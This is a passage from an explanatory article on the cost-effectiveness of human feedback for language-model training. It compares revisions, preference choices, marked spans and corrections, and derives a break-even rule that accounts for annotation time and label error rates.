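| Revised responses | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| Choices between the model's own responses | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
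| Choices between other models' responses | 1.10 | 0.80 | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| New responses by GPT-4-turbo | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

On the June questions, DPO scored more than 3 points higher when trained on choices between the model's own responses than on revisions, while APO-zero scored 3 points higher with revisions. A developer who tested only DPO would have concluded that the revisions were almost useless. The gap with APO-zero shrank to 0.6 points on the August questions, and on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, the best model trained on choices did better than the best one trained on revisions. Each result comes from the best of a run's 18 checkpoints, picked by their score on the test itself, so luck may account for some of the differences.

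The last row controls for who wrote the preferred text. GPT-4-turbo wrote it in both the first row and the last, but training on its new responses made the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that revisions work because they change little besides what they improve. But on average, a revision and its original had only 43 per cent of their distinct tokens in common, compared with 39 per cent for two independent responses from the same model. A human corrector who keeps 57 of 60 words isolates the improvement much better, but nobody seems to have tested such pairs against choices in the same way.

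The researchers recommend APO-zero when the preferred texts are better than the model's own output, and APO-down when they are worse. This may explain why APO-down did best in the study of marked spans, where the model wrote its own repairs. It may also explain why StalePO needed a similar loss for corrections of an older system's output.

### Equal hours or equal examples

Only the studies in the first three rows below compare methods at roughly equal annotation time.

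| Study | Comparison | Annotation time |
|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | All marks and one fifth of the corrections | About equal |
| Wu and colleagues | Marks with rewriting and six comparisons | About 6 minutes per question for both |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Choices with and without marks | 9 per cent more with marks, as reported |
| Yu and colleagues | 200 corrections and about ten times as many rankings | Unequal, counts examples only |
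| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Revisions and choices for the same prompts | No human annotators |
| Li and colleagues | Detailed scores and choices for the same responses | No human annotators |

The differences at equal time were small, apart from the Elo gain from marked spans, which includes the effect of the model's own revisions.

### Better choices from the same budget

A developer with a limited budget can do better than most of these experiments by selecting the most useful comparisons. If a model already assigns a 90 per cent probability to one response being better, a label with 84 per cent accuracy adds only 0.14 bits of information. If the model assigns equal probability to both responses, the same label adds 0.37 bits, 2.6 times as much.

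Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated this kind of selection with 100 items of known value. Their method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. After each round, it pairs items whose next comparison is hardest to predict. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat the result this method reached with fewer than 2,500 on average, about seven times as many.

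That is the most favorable evidence for comparisons, but it comes from simulated annotators ranking a fixed list, and the researchers didn't train a language model. Developers usually have only a few responses to each prompt, so a tournament helps less. Annotators also have to wait for the results of one round before starting the next.

The selection rule also has a weakness. It scores a pair by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the first item wins, so it favors pairs with a probability near one half. The estimate can be near one half because the method has too little data on the pair or because the two items are equally good, and another label helps only in the first case. With real annotators, a rule like this could spend much of the budget on pairs of equally good items.

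Selection can also improve marking and correction, for example by sending editors only responses that probably contain errors. It therefore gives comparisons an advantage only if a developer uses it for comparisons alone.

When labels are for training, the budget is usually better spent on labeling new pairs than on repeating labels. At 84 per cent accuracy, about 2.1 pairs labeled once are worth as much as one clean choice. Collecting three votes on every pair reduces the number of pairs needed, but takes about 4 votes to match one clean choice. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree reduces this to about 3. By the formula from Chowdhury and colleagues, labeling new pairs is better at every error rate below 50 per cent. Some repeats are still useful for estimating the error rate, and more may be worthwhile when new prompts are scarce, as with confidential medical records.

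### The break-even rule

A richer label is worth buying when it improves the model more per hour of annotation than a simpler one. If one correction improves a model as much as three choices, the developer should buy corrections as long as each takes less than three times as long as a choice.

To include noise, let $G$ be the number of error-free choices that one error-free rich label is worth. By the rule for noisy pairs, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ leaves a label with $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of its value. The richer label wins when

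$$G \times \frac{(1-2\varepsilon_r)^2}{(1-2\varepsilon_c)^2} > \frac{t_r}{t_c},$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ and $t_r$ are the error rate and time for the rich label, and $\varepsilon_c$ and $t_c$ are those for the choice. Applying the rule to marks and edits is an assumption, since Chowdhury and colleagues derived it only for reversed pairs.

The table shows the smallest $G$ at which the richer label breaks even, if 16 per cent of choices are wrong.

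| Time compared with a choice | 5% errors | 16% errors | 25% errors | 35% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 2 times | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| 5 times | 2.9 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 25.7 |

Suppose $G$ is 3, because a response has three faults and each teaches the model about as much as one choice. With 5 per cent errors, the richer label is a slightly better use of annotation time even if it takes five times as long as a choice. With 16 per cent, it is better at twice the time but worse at five times. With 25 per cent, it is better only if it takes hardly any longer than a choice, and with 35 per cent it is always worse. The experts' edits to French abstracts, with an average push of 53 per cent, correspond to an error rate of about 23 per cent.

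The answer also depends on how hard the choices are. If annotators agree with a kappa of only 0.20, about 28 per cent of choices are wrong, and every number in the table falls by more than half. A rich label with 16 per cent errors that takes five times as long as a choice then breaks even at a $G$ of 2.1 instead of 5. If the developer instead selects comparisons that are 2.6 times as informative but doesn't select texts for correction, every number rises by that factor. With a $G$ of 3 and 16 per cent errors, the rich label would then be a better use of annotators' time if it took 1.1 times as long as a choice, but not if it took twice as long.

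The gain that Yu and colleagues measured already includes the effect of annotators' mistakes, so it can be used directly in the simpler form of the rule. At the speeds assumed earlier, four words read per second and 15 seconds per correction, and with 8 seconds for deciding, correcting a 64-word description with 2.65 faults takes about 64 seconds and comparing two such descriptions takes 40. Looking at the image would add the same time to both. Correction takes 1.6 times as long as comparison, so it would still be more useful per hour of annotation if the true gain were only a fifth of the tenfold figure.

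In the earlier example with two 400-word responses, correcting two faults took only 1.13 times as long as choosing, so corrections with 25 per cent errors would break even at a $G$ of about 2.1. If the same responses had 80 faults, correcting them would take about 1,430 seconds, or 6.2 times as long as choosing, and the required $G$ would rise to 11.5. But a correction with 80 fixes should also teach the model more than one with two.
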